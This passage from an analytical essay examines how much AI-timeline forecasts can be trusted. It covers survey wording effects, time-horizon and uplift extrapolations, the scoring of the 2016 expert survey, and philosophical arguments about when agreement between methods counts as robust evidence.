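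One of the institute's researchers, replying in a personal capacity, said that panellists had to choose the scenario that *best matched* their view, so those who expected slower progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. The "best matched" instruction answers the complaint that sceptics had nothing to choose, but not the worry about anchoring. The post's author rightly points out that the effect of a question's wording can't be measured from one version alone.

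The other, more damaging objection was that the institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

The two numbers can coincide. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if it happened and 5% if it didn't. The average share over both outcomes is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5%, or about 31%, close to the probability. But the *most likely* share is 5%, and a panellist could reasonably give that instead. The reported 23% may mix both kinds of answer.

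In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction concerns only this question, so it doesn't undermine the 2050 date. But it shows that readers can misinterpret a headline number even when the panel was recruited and questioned with care.

### Thresholds in trend extrapolation

Extrapolating a trend still requires someone to decide what level counts as success, although it seems less exposed to wording because the data are measurements. METR's time-horizon chart plots the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. A system's horizon can be the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time or 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon is shorter.

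Suppose a system's 50% horizon is eight times its 80% horizon. Eight is three doublings, so if horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches any given task length a year after the 50% horizon does. A year matters little for a milestone expected in 2047, but it's a large part of the wait for one expected in 2028.

The required length is also a matter of judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explains that Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required of an Automated Coder from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. Getting from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his estimate of the current pace. His forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, so roughly a third of the move may have come from the shorter requirement. The rest came from newer data and a faster estimated trend.

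The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that choosing the right threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and real work is messier. In OpenAI's data on its own internal work, the horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If benchmark and real-work horizons keep growing at different rates, no fixed correction will turn a benchmark date into a date for real work.

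Lifland and colleagues had been looking for alternatives to the time-horizon method, partly because they weren't sure what horizon an Automated Coder would need. Their favourite is to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the present uplift is u, the part of it above 1 doubles every five months and an Automated Coder needs an uplift of 20, then the wait in months is

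5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimate for u in August was 2, which gives 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends little on how the milestone is defined, since requiring an uplift of 32, as the group's full model does in its median case, adds less than four months.

The present uplift affects the forecast much more. An April survey of Anthropic's staff gave a geometric mean uplift of 4, which would mean a wait of 13 months. A METR study of developers found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would mean a wait of 44 months. Lifland and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's employees overestimate their uplift, so a forecast built on a trend can still depend on how people answered a questionnaire.

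Revenue is less open to interpretation, but nobody knows how much of it would indicate AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from combined revenue of about $20 billion at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year, and reaches $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A threshold of $10 trillion would be reached only about twenty months earlier. As with uplift, exponential growth makes the threshold less important than the assumption that growth will continue.

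In August, Lifland and colleagues found that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. But all three used the same model and differed only in how they set the amount of "effective compute" an Automated Coder would need. Less than three months later, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, an outcome with less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of the August model.

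### The progress researchers say they have seen

The 2023 survey's 19-year projection, based on researchers' reports of past progress, didn't require them to name a future year or a probability. Someone who has worked in an area for T years and thinks it has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level has, at the same rate,

T × (1 − f) / f

years to go. Eight years of work and 30% of the distance, for example, leave about 19 years, the same as the survey's median.

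The 19-year projection is close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. But this doesn't show that the HLMI date is their considered view, because the projection is for a typical area and both milestones depend on the slowest one. Respondents could consistently expect a typical area to take 19 years and the last occupation to take 93. The 19- and 24-year figures may be close only because respondents had typical areas in mind when they answered about HLMI.

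The projection is also sensitive to the fraction. In the example above, using 20% instead of 30% lengthens the wait to 32 years, and using 40% shortens it to 12. Few people could confidently say which figure describes their field, particularly as "human level" can mean an average person or the best specialist. No experiment has tested how much the wording of this particular question affects the answer.

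### Agreement on direction

Forecasting methods that give different dates may still all shift towards earlier ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this shift across surveys, prediction markets and compute models as a robust signal, but warns that the dates themselves depend on definitions and methods.

Recent revisions mostly support this. Between the 2022 and 2024 rounds, the survey's HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2042 and its FAOL date from 2164 to 2098. Metaculus's date fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. But moving in the same direction is a much weaker form of agreement than giving the same date. The FAOL and Metaculus dates both moved earlier and are still 67 years apart.

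Forecasts of human-level AI haven't always been revised in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 earlier surveys on the subject. Most of the surveys' pooled dates fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. Someone extrapolating from this shift in 2019 would have expected the dates to keep getting later.

The 2019 survey also re-surveyed some of the 2016 respondents, which earlier projects hadn't done. The researchers contacted all 352 of them and could match the answers of 49 who replied. The pooled HLMI date for those 49 moved from 2062 in 2016 to 2076 in 2019, so the expected wait grew from about 46 years to about 57. The change wasn't statistically significant, and people educated in Asia, who tend to expect HLMI sooner, were less common among those who replied than among those who didn't. But each person answered in the same format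 both times, so neither the format nor a change of respondents can have caused the shift.

A larger group of new respondents in 2019 gave a date of 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for 2016 with the same pooling method. But the 2019 milestone was easier to reach than HLMI, because machines only had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the *median* paid worker. If the new respondents took that definition literally, giving a similar date for an easier milestone means the field's expectations had moved later, as those of the 49 had.

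Even the AI Futures Project's comparisons with its own scenario, AI 2027, can give opposite results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August 2026 the group's estimate of the pace was 70–90%, still slower than the scenario. In November, however, the group judged AI's contribution to the speed of research to be five months ahead of the scenario.

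In the first half of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, but Metaculus did not. Grace and colleagues cite 2031 as the Metaculus forecast in 2025, probably from the question on the first general AI system. If so, the forecast had moved to October 2032 by July 2026, still about six years away. Over roughly the same period, Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder more than a year earlier.

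## Forecasts that can already be checked

Grace and colleagues don't know which of their two formats gives more accurate dates, but AI systems have already reached some of the survey's nearer milestones, so some of the forecasts can be checked. Only the 2016 answers are old enough to be much use, because the earliest fixed-years forecasts about tasks from the 2022 and 2023 rounds are for 2032 and 2033.

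### Scoring the 2016 answers

The 2016 round covered 32 narrow tasks. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years later. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year to implement a task, he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15, compared with about nine implied by the respondents' median answers.

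He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

The researchers scored 0.19, where lower is better and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. When Levermore randomly shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

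There is still little evidence of forecasting skill. Someone who gave every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that AI had achieved, would have scored about 0.21, although they could have known that percentage only in hindsight. Levermore soon changed his mind about two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining a program's moves in a game, and the researchers' score rose to 0.21.

He scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the first date in the fixed-years question was still more than three years away. Nobody appears to have published separate scores for the two formats. The nearest substitute is his test of how the researchers would have scored if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, much as a fixed-years group might. Their score would have worsened from 0.19 to about 0.27, and shortening every expected time by the same factor would have made it about as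 bad.

Levermore's method exaggerates this apparent advantage of the fixed-probabilities answers. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability that respondents had been given. Five tasks had a median 50% date of 5 or 5.5 years, just inside his cut-off, so lengthening the waits by only a fifth dropped all five from 50% to 10%. That shift alone raised the overall score to 0.25. If he had interpolated linearly between the answers, the StarCraft forecast would have fallen only from 54% to 44%. He acknowledges that the rounding penalises the forecasts unfairly, and describes his work as a quickly produced blog post.

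### Both formats on the same tasks

The results page for AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers for all 32 tasks in both formats. Adding up the probabilities for a given date shows how many tasks the answers in each format implied AI could do by then.

| Time since the survey | Expected from fixed years | Expected from fixed probabilities | Judged feasible |
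|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years (early 2022) | about 7 | about 9 | 10 (7 to 15), by Levermore |
| 10 years (mid-2026) | about 13 | about 18 | no published count |

The fixed-probabilities figures use straight lines between the medians. The fixed-years figure for 2022 is rougher, since it assumes the chance of each task rose steadily from zero to the 10-year answer.

Levermore's count of 10 is closer to the fixed-probabilities figure, but his interval includes both formats' figures. The 10-year answers should distinguish the formats better. The 10 years ended in mid-2026, but his rule allows another year for feasible tasks to appear in public, so the fair time to count is mid-2027. Even then, an interval as wide as his could contain both 13 and 18.

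A better test would focus on the tasks where the formats disagree. Under the fixed-probabilities medians, 28 tasks had at least an even chance within 10 years, compared with 16 under the fixed-years medians. The 12 tasks that differ include telephone banking, composing a Top 40 song and building a two-legged robot that outruns the fastest humans over 5 kilometres. If AI could do most of them by mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities answers were better on this measure.

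Such a test would also have to allow for exceptions to the format effect. Levermore sampled ten tasks and found that asking about fixed years didn't always produce the later forecast. Across all 32 tasks, the fixed-years group gave a lower chance at 10 years for 23, the same chance for five and a higher chance for four, including assembling LEGO and imitating a Taylor Swift song.

### Why early scoring favours early dates

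A list of AI's best-known successes can't show which format produced more accurate forecasts. Everything on the list has already happened, so the format that produced higher probabilities always looks more accurate. A group that gave every task a 100% chance of being achieved immediately would get a perfect score, because the list leaves out the tasks the group got wrong.

Four of the 2016 tasks illustrate this. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 Atari games in 2020. GPT-4, which could plausibly write a good high-school history essay, came out in 2023. In 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on a past paper from the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, well above the best human score. The status of the tasks in the last two rows of the table is more debatable, and the example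 first assumes that AI couldn't do them by mid-2026.

| Task | Feasible by mid-2026? | Chance from fixed probabilities | Chance from fixed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | Yes | 90% | 70% |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Write a high-grade history essay | Yes | 65% | 25% |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | Yes | 7% | 5% |
| Match human staff at telephone banking | Assumed not | 90% | 40% |
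| Beat top Go players after only as many games as they have played | Assumed not | 55% | 10% |

On the first four tasks, fixed probabilities get a Brier score of 0.31 and fixed years get 0.45, so fixed probabilities look clearly better. Including the last two tasks changes the scores to 0.39 and 0.33, which favors fixed years. If a judge decided that AI could do both of those tasks, the scores would be 0.24 and 0.50, again favoring fixed probabilities. Which format scores better therefore depends on two debatable cases, and six hand-picked tasks can't show which format is better in general.

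For the Putnam question, the median 50% date was 35 years away among respondents given fixed probabilities and 50 years away among those given fixed years, but a program reached the milestone in about nine years. The difference due to wording was small compared with the error both groups made.

Levermore scored all 32 tasks, including the 22 he thought AI hadn't yet managed, which avoids the bias of counting only successes. He still had to decide what counted as success. In the comments on a cross-posted version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a reader graded an essay by GPT-3.5 and judged that it didn't deserve a high mark. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, though he hadn't looked into it closely. He believed GPT-4's abilities were already developed by his February 2023 cut-off, but he left his scoring unchanged. A difference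 of a few weeks in when a company releases a model can therefore change whether a forecast counts as right.

The later rounds will be even harder to score. Grace and colleagues kept all the 2016 tasks in the questionnaire, whether or not they thought AI could already do them. Their fitted curves also start at zero, so the pooled 50% date for a task that AI could already do will always be too late in either format.

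### Forecasts for the end of 2025

More recent forecasts are easier to score because the questions had numerical answers. The 2025 AI forecasting survey, the contest whose median entrant expected HLMI by 2030, asked 421 people to predict results for the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the answers with the contest's organisers. Most entrants found the survey through posts on X or a newsletter, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI.

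| Question | Level given or known at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
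| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The entrants forecast benchmark results well, although they underestimated progress on Cybench by 20 points. They were much less accurate on revenue, which was almost twice what they expected. Even people who expected HLMI unusually soon underestimated how fast AI companies would grow.

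Some of the revenue error may have come from the question's outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the true total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If the entrants had expected the same growth from the correct figure, their median forecast would have been about $22 billion. The outdated number could explain around 40% of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

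The contest's most useful result for the survey of researchers is that entrants who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, though the earlier group tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A forecast for HLMI depends on more than the next year's test scores. Two people can both predict that a system will solve 80% of a set of programming problems by December and still disagree about HLMI by decades, if one thinks that such systems will soon be able to run a company and the other thinks that most of the difficulty lies outside the test. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He and Lifland differ greatly over how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress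 towards it.

The comparison also covers a narrow range of dates. Half of the entrants expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040, so about four-fifths of the "late" group had dates in the 2030s. Very few entrants can have had a date as late as 2057, the pooled date from the fixed-years format in 2023, let alone the 2116 date for FAOL. The contest therefore can't show whether people with dates that late are worse at predicting the near future.

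The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median date for AGI is much later, seem to have been too cautious. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The institute also found that, between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact by 2040.

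These errors give some reason to prefer earlier dates, and so to lean slightly towards the fixed-probabilities answers. But an expert who has underestimated benchmark scores can correct that mistake and still expect AGI around 2050, for the same reason that Erdil can expect rapid progress on tests and a long wait for human-level AI. The correction should change the expert's AGI date only to the extent that the date depended on expecting slow benchmark progress.

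## What agreement shows when one method is unstable

Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several at least partly independent methods reach it. His reason is that such methods are less likely to all fail than any one of them is. If three methods each have a 30% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%. The argument is even stronger for dates, because methods that failed would also have to give the same wrong year to agree.

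The calculation does not hold if the methods can fail together. If there is a 20% chance that a shared fault makes all three fail, the chance that all three fail is at least 20%, and adding a fourth method with the same fault wouldn't lower it. Wimsatt describes agreement caused by a shared fault as illusory robustness and warns that such faults are hard to detect.

The main example in his chapter, reprinted by Soler, Trizio and colleagues in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (2012), is group selection, which is natural selection acting on whole groups instead of individuals. Biologists had built twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overpower individual selection working in the opposite direction. He re-examined the models and found five recurring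 unrealistic assumptions. Every model included at least three of them, and each assumption on its own made group selection look weaker. Some of the modellers had been sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice against it can't explain why they all erred in the same direction.

Forecasts of AI also share at least one assumption, that nothing will seriously disrupt progress. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. A major war or a strict treaty could make all of these dates too early, and the agreement between the forecasts doesn't show how likely that is.

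### A method that disagrees with itself

In psychological testing, a measure is reliable if very similar ways of measuring the same thing agree, and it has convergent validity if very different ways agree. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, wanted researchers to examine both. The survey's two formats are very similar, yet one gives 17 years until HLMI and the other gives 34.

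Suppose a bathroom scale shows 60 kg when you stand on your left foot and 120 kg when you stand on your right. If your doctor's scale then shows 62 kg, the left-foot reading was probably about right. But this agreement is little evidence that the bathroom scale is reliable, because you needed the doctor's scale to know which reading to believe.

Campbell and Fiske also thought that a good test should give different results when it measures different things. The survey questions may do badly by this standard too, since the easier milestone in Zhang and colleagues' survey got much the same date as HLMI. The two dates come from separate surveys, so this is only weak evidence.

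When the wording stays the same, the survey can give very consistent results, as it did for the HLMI date between 2016 and 2022. Whether this consistency counts in the survey's favour depends on how an unreliable source would behave. Hartmann and Bovens (2001), in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*, showed that two positive results from one instrument sometimes support a hypothesis more strongly than one positive result from each of two instruments.

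Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being accurate. If it isn't accurate, it gives a positive result 20% of the time at random. Two positive results from this instrument multiply the odds of the hypothesis by

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 7.25.

One positive result from each of two such instruments multiplies them by only

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)² / (0.8 × 0.2)² ≈ 5.1.

The single instrument does better because one that gives random results would rarely be positive twice, so a second positive result makes it more likely that the instrument is accurate.

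*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) instead treats a bad source as consistently biased. An instrument biased towards positive results will give a second positive result whatever the truth is. The repeat then adds nothing, and the odds rise by a factor of only 2.25, so two separate instruments are better. The AI survey resembles this case more closely, since the fixed-years format produced later dates in round after round. Consistent answers to the same question therefore don't show that those answers are accurate.

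Varied evidence isn't always better, even when the sources are probably reliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found exceptions among such sources and concluded that the principle is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". The exceptions arise when the sources test different consequences of a hypothesis. Two reports about the same consequence can establish it firmly, which sometimes supports the hypothesis more than weak evidence for two consequences does.

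### What a match has to rule out

Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that independence is the wrong thing to look for. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jostling in water. He saw the same motion with pollen from other plants, so it wasn't peculiar to the first one. Then he saw it with powdered minerals, so the particles didn't have to be organic. These experiments were nearly identical and could have shared many faults, but each was still useful because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

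On this account, a new method adds support if the favoured explanation predicts that it will give the same result and a rival that hasn't been ruled out predicts that it won't. One rival explanation of the 2047 date is that it largely results from the survey's wording. A match with Metaculus does little to rule this out, because a date produced by wording could easily be close to Metaculus's by chance. Changing the wording is a much better test, and the survey's date changed when the wording did.

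Schupbach mentions a similar case from biology. Early electron micrographs showed bag-shaped structures in bacteria, which biologists named mesosomes. They appeared with some methods of preparing the sample but not others, and biologists concluded that the preparation had created them. The comparison is a little unfair to the survey, since changing the format moves the HLMI date by 17 years rather than making it disappear, and both dates are before 2060.

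Forecasts also differ from Brown's experiments because nobody has observed the event yet. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, points out that a fact about the world can't by itself explain why several models agree on it. In the same way, an event alone doesn't explain why a newspaper reported it, because the reporters must also have done their job properly.

HLMI's arrival in 2047 likewise couldn't explain why people in 2023 gave dates near 2047. The explanation would have to be that HLMI will arrive around then and that both methods were good enough to predict this. The wording experiments count against the claim that both methods were good enough. Harris also argues that Schupbach's account doesn't work for models that make incompatible assumptions about the world. That may rule out some comparisons between forecasting models, such as comparing those that assume the main obstacle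 is computation with those that assume it is missing discoveries.

### How much a match is worth

A rough calculation can show how much evidence the wording effects remove. It compares two hypotheses about the survey and one other method. The first is that both methods track the true date, so their dates differ from it only by ordinary errors. The second is that at least one method doesn't, so its date has little to do with the true one and the two methods' dates could be far apart.

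Forecasting errors tend to be proportional to the wait, so the calculation uses the natural logarithm of years ahead. On this scale, a difference of 0.1 is a difference of about 10% in the wait, and doubling the wait adds 0.69. Suppose the survey has an error of 0.2 apart from its wording, the other method has an error of 0.3, and the survey's wording adds an error of f. If these errors are independent and follow bell curves, the gap between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of

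s = √(0.2² + 0.3² + f²).

If one method doesn't track the truth, suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 1.0 in total, including any effect of wording. A bell curve's height at its centre is inversely proportional to its width, so exact agreement is 1/s times as likely if both methods track the truth. For a gap of size d, the factor is

(1/s) × exp[−(d²/2) × (1/s² − 1)].

When two formats give waits that differ by a factor of two, the waits are 0.69 apart on a natural-log scale. Each is half that distance from their midpoint, so f is about 0.35. The roughly fourfold difference between HLMI and FAOL makes f about 0.68. The table gives the odds for or against both methods tracking the truth, starting from even odds.

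| Effect of wording | f | Exact match | Waits differ by a factor of 1.5 | Waits differ by a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.8 to 1 for | 1.6 to 1 for | 220 to 1 against |
| Twofold | 0.35 | 2.0 to 1 for | 1.6 to 1 for | 9 to 1 against |
| Fourfold | 0.68 | 1.3 to 1 for | 1.2 to 1 for | 1.5 to 1 against |

Someone who starts out 50% confident that both methods track the truth would become 73% confident after the two methods' results matched exactly, if wording had no effect. Their confidence would rise to 67% if wording had a twofold effect, and to only 57% if it had a fourfold effect.

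The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of these errors. The 1.0 is especially uncertain. If it were 1.5, an exact match would give a factor of 4.2 with no wording effect, 3.0 with a twofold effect and 1.9 with a fourfold one. All three factors are higher than with 1.0, but a fourfold effect still removes slightly more than half of the factor, so the proportional loss is about the same with either value.

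Forecasts from different methods rarely match exactly. In 2023 the survey's predicted wait for HLMI was 1.5 times as long as Metaculus's. With a gap that size, the factor is about 1.6 whether wording has no effect or a twofold effect, because the two dates were too far apart to be strong evidence even if wording had no effect.

When a survey's answers depend on its wording, disagreement with other methods loses even more of its value as evidence than agreement does. A fourfold gap between methods would be overwhelming evidence that at least one was wrong if wording had no effect, but it is hardly evidence at all when wording alone can change the survey's answer fourfold. Dismissing the survey because its FAOL date is far from other forecasts is therefore much the same mistake as trusting it because its HLMI date is close to them.

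### Choosing among four wordings

The calculation assumes that someone chose the survey date before seeing the other method's date. But the survey has two milestones and two formats, so it asks four versions of the question. In Adamczewski's small sample, most of the articles that quoted a date gave only the HLMI date.

If the format doubles the wait for FAOL as well as for HLMI, the four versions would give waits of about 17, 34, 66 and 131 years. Suppose another method is worthless, and its wait is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 200 years on a logarithmic scale. If a match means being within a factor of 1.25, this method would match a version chosen in advance 15% of the time, but at least one of the four about 60% of the time.

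If a good method were certain to match a version chosen in advance, a match would multiply the odds that the method is good by 1/0.15, or 6.7. If a match with any of the four versions counts, the factor is at most 1/0.6, or 1.7.

Something like this could easily have happened in 2023. The fixed-probabilities date for HLMI, about 2040, was within three years of the dates from Metaculus, Cotra and Samotsvety. The fixed-years date, about 2057, was within five years of Karnofsky's judgement and the biological anchors model. If AI Impacts had used either format alone, readers could have found other forecasts to support its date.

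People can make this kind of selection in good faith. Grace and colleagues published both dates and pointed out the mismatch with other forecasts. But someone who believes HLMI is the more sensible question *because* its date is closer to the other forecasts has already used the agreement to choose the date, so they can't also use it as evidence that the date is right.

Very close agreement should also raise suspicion. With a twofold wording effect, the survey's wait would come within 5% of another method's only about 8% of the time, even if both methods were otherwise accurate. If several methods repeatedly came that close to the survey, their accuracy would be a poor explanation. Other possible explanations include luck, selection and copying. Metaculus forecasters can read about the survey, and AI researchers can look at Metaculus. One way to check for copying is to see whether a platform's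 date moves towards the survey's in the weeks after the survey comes out, when no other important news has appeared.

### Rival readings of the wording results

A sceptic could say that the survey isn't a forecasting method, because most respondents have no settled belief to report. The format effect and the round numbers respondents gave for FAOL both support this. If they made up their answers on the spot, it would hardly matter whether those answers matched the dates from other methods.

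But an answer made up on the spot can still contain information. If you ask people how far it is to a town they have never visited, they may answer differently in miles and kilometres but still know that it is closer than the capital. In the 2016 round, the researchers' forecasts for narrow tasks scored clearly better than the same forecasts shuffled at random, so they had some idea of which tasks would come first. Even if wording changes the forecast for HLMI by a factor of two, the forecast still gives a good deal of information about whether HLMI is years, decades or centuries away. The sceptic is right to distrust the exact date but goes too far in rejecting the survey completely.

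Averaging over different wordings may remove most of the error. The published HLMI date already does this to some extent, since its wait of 24 years is about the geometric mean of the 17-year and 34-year waits. If the errors of different wordings were independent, averaging two of them would reduce f from 0.35 to 0.25, and an exact match would be worth 2.3 instead of 2.0. With many more wordings, its value would approach 2.8.

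However, the errors may not be independent. Neither HLMI format asks respondents to think about the last occupation to be automated. If that omission makes people give dates that are too early, both formats share the error and averaging them doesn't reduce it. Averaging the twelve models of group selection wouldn't have corrected their mistakes either. To reduce shared errors by averaging, organisers would need wordings that differ in many more ways, and would have to choose them before seeing which ones gave plausible dates.

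Another defense of the survey treats tasks and occupations as different events. On this reading, the fourfold gap isn't a wording error, and comparing the FAOL date with forecasts of other events is unfair. Only the format effect would then count against the survey, so an exact match would be worth 2.0 instead of 1.3. The late date for the occupation of AI researcher gives this reading some support.

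Only forecasts of the same event should be compared, and this rule also applies to the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compared that date with forecasts of general or transformative AI, none of which used the survey's definition. Applying the rule strictly therefore removes most of the survey's corroboration as well as its apparent internal contradiction.

Matching the targets wouldn't remove all disagreement either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timing.

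Another possible response to surveys' sensitivity to wording is to rely on other methods instead. A compute model or a trend in test scores doesn't depend on whether a researcher was asked for a year or a probability. If one of these methods were known to be accurate, we could even use it to check which survey format to trust, as with the doctor's scale.

This is reasonable if the other method is accurate, but nobody has shown that any of the alternatives is. Platforms, panels and even some trend extrapolations also depend on how people answer questions. Few of these methods have had wording experiments like the AI survey's, so their wording errors are unknown and may not be zero. If the other method in the calculation had its own wording error of 0.35, an exact match would be worth 1.6 instead of 2.0. The survey may look worse than the other methods partly because its organisers did more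 to test it.

### Whether the shift to earlier dates is robust

RAND's report defends a more modest conclusion, which is that the shift to earlier dates is robust even though the dates themselves are not.

The best argument for this is that a constant wording error cancels out when the same question is asked twice, just as a scale that always reads double can still show whether you have lost weight.

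The survey's recent rounds fit this argument better than RAND's figures suggest. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait fell by almost the same proportion under both definitions, about 37% for HLMI and about 35% for FAOL. Both waits fell again in the 2024 round, by 25% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL. RAND says that the size of the 2023 shift "varies substantially" between definitions because it compares the shifts in years, 13 for HLMI and 48 for FAOL.

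When two waits fall by about the same percentage, the gap between them in years shrinks too. The shrinking gap between the two milestones therefore isn't separate evidence that the dates are becoming more reliable.

The earlier rounds are a problem for RAND's conclusion. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date hardly moved and the FAOL date moved later, so as of 2022 the survey showed no consistent shift towards earlier dates. The ratio of the wait for FAOL to the wait for HLMI also rose from 2.7 to 3.7 in those six years, so the effect of asking about one milestone instead of the other changed. The argument from cancelling errors requires that effect to be constant.

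Between 2016 and 2024, both dates moved earlier, as new samples of researchers gave shorter waits in answer to nearly the same questions. Almost all of the shift came after 2022. Grace and colleagues describe the year before the 2023 survey as eventful, with the launch of ChatGPT, two widely publicised open letters about AI safety and governments beginning to consider regulation. Forecasters who used other methods saw the same events, so their forecasts may not be independent support for the shift.

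Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can depend on different materials, assumptions or theories and still not be independent in the way an argument from agreement requires. A survey and a forecasting platform use different people and procedures, but both groups can respond to the same chatbot. Their shared shift makes it unlikely that only AI researchers changed their minds. It is much weaker evidence that they were right to do so, because ChatGPT's launch could have misled both groups in the same way if it was a poor guide to how soon machines will do people's jobs.
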